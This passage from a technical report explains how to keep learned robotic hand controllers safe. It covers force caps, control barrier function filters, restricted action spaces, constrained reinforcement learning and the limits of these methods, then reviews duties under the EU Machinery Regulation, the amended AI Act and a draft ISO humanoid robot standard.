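Changing the shape of the hand can help more than changing the cap. A soft cover over the gap beside the joint would keep people's fingers out of the place where the force is highest. Widening the narrowest part of the fingertip to 0.4 cm² would double the force that the pressure limit permits, to 80 N. Neither change requires knowledge of the policy.

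### Monitors and barrier functions

A fixed cap applies even when nobody is near. A separate monitor, preferably running on its own processor, can be more selective because it reads the sensors and overrides the policy only when the hand approaches a limit. The simplest monitor stops the hand, which can be unsafe midway through a change of grip. A gentler one alters each command only as much as safety requires.

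Control barrier functions do this. The designer chooses a function h of the system's state x that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The controller must then always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x),

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it nears zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts in the safe region therefore stays there, provided that the model is right and the controller acts continuously.

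If the policy requests the command u_π, a filter sends the closest command that satisfies the inequality:

minimise ‖u − u_π‖² subject to ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α h(x).

Here f(x, u) is the physical model's prediction of how fast the state will change. Like a simple limit on commands, the condition does not involve the policy's weights, so it requires no proof about the network.

To limit a fingertip's force F to 40 N, the designer can set h = 40 − F. If the force rises by k newtons for each millimetre that the finger closes, and the finger closes at speed v, then dF/dt = kv and the inequality becomes

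v ≤ α (40 − F)/k.

With k = 1 N per millimetre and α = 10 per second, the finger may close at up to 400 millimetres per second when the force is zero, 100 when it is 30 N and 10 when it is 39 N. At 40 N it must stop closing.

The guarantee can fail if the filter is slow and the model is wrong. Suppose the filter updates every 50 milliseconds, the interval between commands in ReDex. A finger moving at 400 mm per second closes by 20 mm in that time. If the contact is as soft as the model predicts, the force rises to 20 N, which is safe. If the contact is five times as stiff, the force reaches 100 N before the filter can react. At 1,000 updates a second, the finger would close by only 0.4 mm between updates, and the force would rise by 2 N even against the stiffer contact. The filter should therefore run in the fast inner loop rather than at the policy's slower rate.

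It also needs a good measurement of force. Some hands can measure force without touch sensors. Pei cites the DexHand 021, which estimates it from the behaviour of its joints with errors below 0.2 N. But a designer would have to check that accuracy on a worn hand as well as a new one.

### Restricted actions and constrained training

Another option is to reduce the risk of harm by restricting what the policy can command. DextrAH-G, a 2024 grasping system from NVIDIA, uses an arm and a four-fingered hand with 23 motors between them. Its policy outputs only a target position and orientation for the palm and a few numbers that describe coordinated finger movements. A conventional controller turns these outputs into joint motion, while keeping the joints within their limits and steering the robot away from collisions with itself and the table.

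This makes wild motions much less likely and simplifies learning because the policy outputs fewer numbers. But a few coordinated movements that suit grasping cannot reproduce everything that 16 independent finger joints can do. A policy restricted to them probably could not turn one face of a Rubik's cube while holding the others still. The lower controller can also avoid only obstacles included in its input, so it needs another sensor to detect a person's hand.

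Constrained RL changes the training instead. The designer defines a cost C, such as the number of times the hand squeezes too hard, and a limit d on its average. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

max_π E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

A common method subtracts λC from the reward and adjusts the weight λ during training. λ rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy stays below it. This removes some of the guesswork, because the designer can specify how much effort or force is acceptable and let the algorithm set the weight.

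Constrained RL limits an average, usually measured in simulation. If d allows one excessive squeeze per 100 grasps, a policy that makes 10,000 grasps a day can squeeze too hard 100 times a day and still satisfy the constraint. Constrained RL therefore cannot replace a force cap, which limits every squeeze. It can reduce how often the cap intervenes, which helps because each intervention overrides the policy's command and puts the hand in a state that the policy may not have encountered in training. Including the cap in the simulator during training should also help, because it exposes the policy to those states.

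### What a force cap cannot prevent

A force cap can protect a person from being crushed, but some serious accidents in a kitchen or hospital involve very little force. A robotic hand can drop a pan of hot oil because it gripped too gently, or give a patient the wrong medicine without exceeding any limit on speed, force or pressure.

Held objects can also make a safe force dangerous. Suppose a robotic hand holds a knife whose edge is 0.01 mm wide, and 1 cm of that edge touches someone. The contact area is 0.001 cm², so a force of 5 N produces a pressure of 5,000 N/cm². A force limit set for bare fingers therefore won't protect people from a knife, and the designer needs a different limit for each type of object.

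The robot then has to identify what it is holding. If a neural network recognises the knife and selects the lower limit, people's safety again depends on a learned system that is hard to verify. A mechanical solution, such as a tool holder that only fits approved tools, would avoid this problem but give up much of the flexibility that makes a dexterous hand attractive.

### Duties under European law

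*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It exempts machines built specially for research and temporary use in laboratories, which probably covers many of the hands in the experiments described so far. But a company that sells a robot with a learned hand controller for use in a factory or hotel will have to comply.

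The regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If a machine learning system "ensures" a safety function and its behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving", the maker must follow the strictest procedure and have that system assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check products. Robots in general are not on the regulation's lists of high-risk machinery, so the maker can normally assess the rest of the robot without a notified body.

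| Role of the learned network | Who assesses the safety system |
|---|---|
| It moves the fingers, and a conventional mechanism limits their force | Normally the maker |
| As above, but the force limiter is a safety logic unit sold separately | The limiter's maker, if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement and the maker applies them fully; otherwise a notified body |
| It sets the force limit or decides when to stop the hand, and keeps learning during use | A notified body |
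| It makes the same safety decisions with fixed weights | Open to interpretation |

Harmonised standards are European standards that give makers a recognised way to comply with the law. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new requirements, especially those on AI and cybersecurity.

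The last row of the table matters most for robotic hands, because the policies described so far generally keep fixed weights after training. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that a system trained before sale can still count as self-evolving if it can adapt its behaviour based on that training. On this reading, a notified body would have to assess most learned safety monitors. However, the regulation requires makers to consider hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour after sale, wording that better fits a system that keeps learning than one with fixed weights.

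Official guidance has not settled the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, in November 2026 the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of a new guide, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration, but the drafts on AI safety functions still lacked full approval from the guide's editors. The finished guide will not be legally binding.

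A maker can avoid this uncertainty by using the learned policy for the task and a conventional force limiter for safety. But the policy must still meet the regulation's general requirements. Errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a self-evolving system must not act outside its defined task and space. The machine also must not drop or eject any piece it holds, even if the power fails.

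This last requirement is difficult for a hand to meet. If the power fails, a hand with a locking gearbox will keep hold of a trapped finger as well as a hot pan, while a hand that opens will release both. The designer might add a manual release, or restrict the hand to objects that are harmless when they fall. Where current technology prevents a maker from fully meeting a requirement, the regulation requires the machine to come as close as possible. The requirements also apply only where the hazard exists, so dropping a sponge would rarely matter.

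### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own definition of a safety component, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience does not qualify.

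A policy that carries hot pans may count as a safety component even though it performs no safety function, because its failure could burn somebody. That alone does not make it "high-risk" under the AI Act, because the product must also require outside assessment. A robot with a conventional force limiter normally does not. If the robot also has a learned safety monitor that a notified body must assess, it is less clear whether the task policy is high-risk, because the Machinery Regulation requires that assessment only for the monitor.

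The 2026 amendment also moved most of the rules for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

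### Standards for humanoids

Many dexterous hands are meant for humanoid robots, whose hazards include falling as well as squeezing. ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, dates its start to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, so the standard should be ready around mid-2028. The entry for *prEN ISO 25785-1* from DIN, the German standards body, shows that it is also planned as a European standard.

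The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a robot in a private kitchen. It also leaves out hazards from dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids. Its published scope mentions arms but not hands or fingers. A second part, on integrating these robots into particular applications, is to follow. Given these dates, makers will have to apply the Machinery Regulation to humanoids with dexterous hands for about 18 months before either the new AI requirements or a dedicated humanoid standard is in place.
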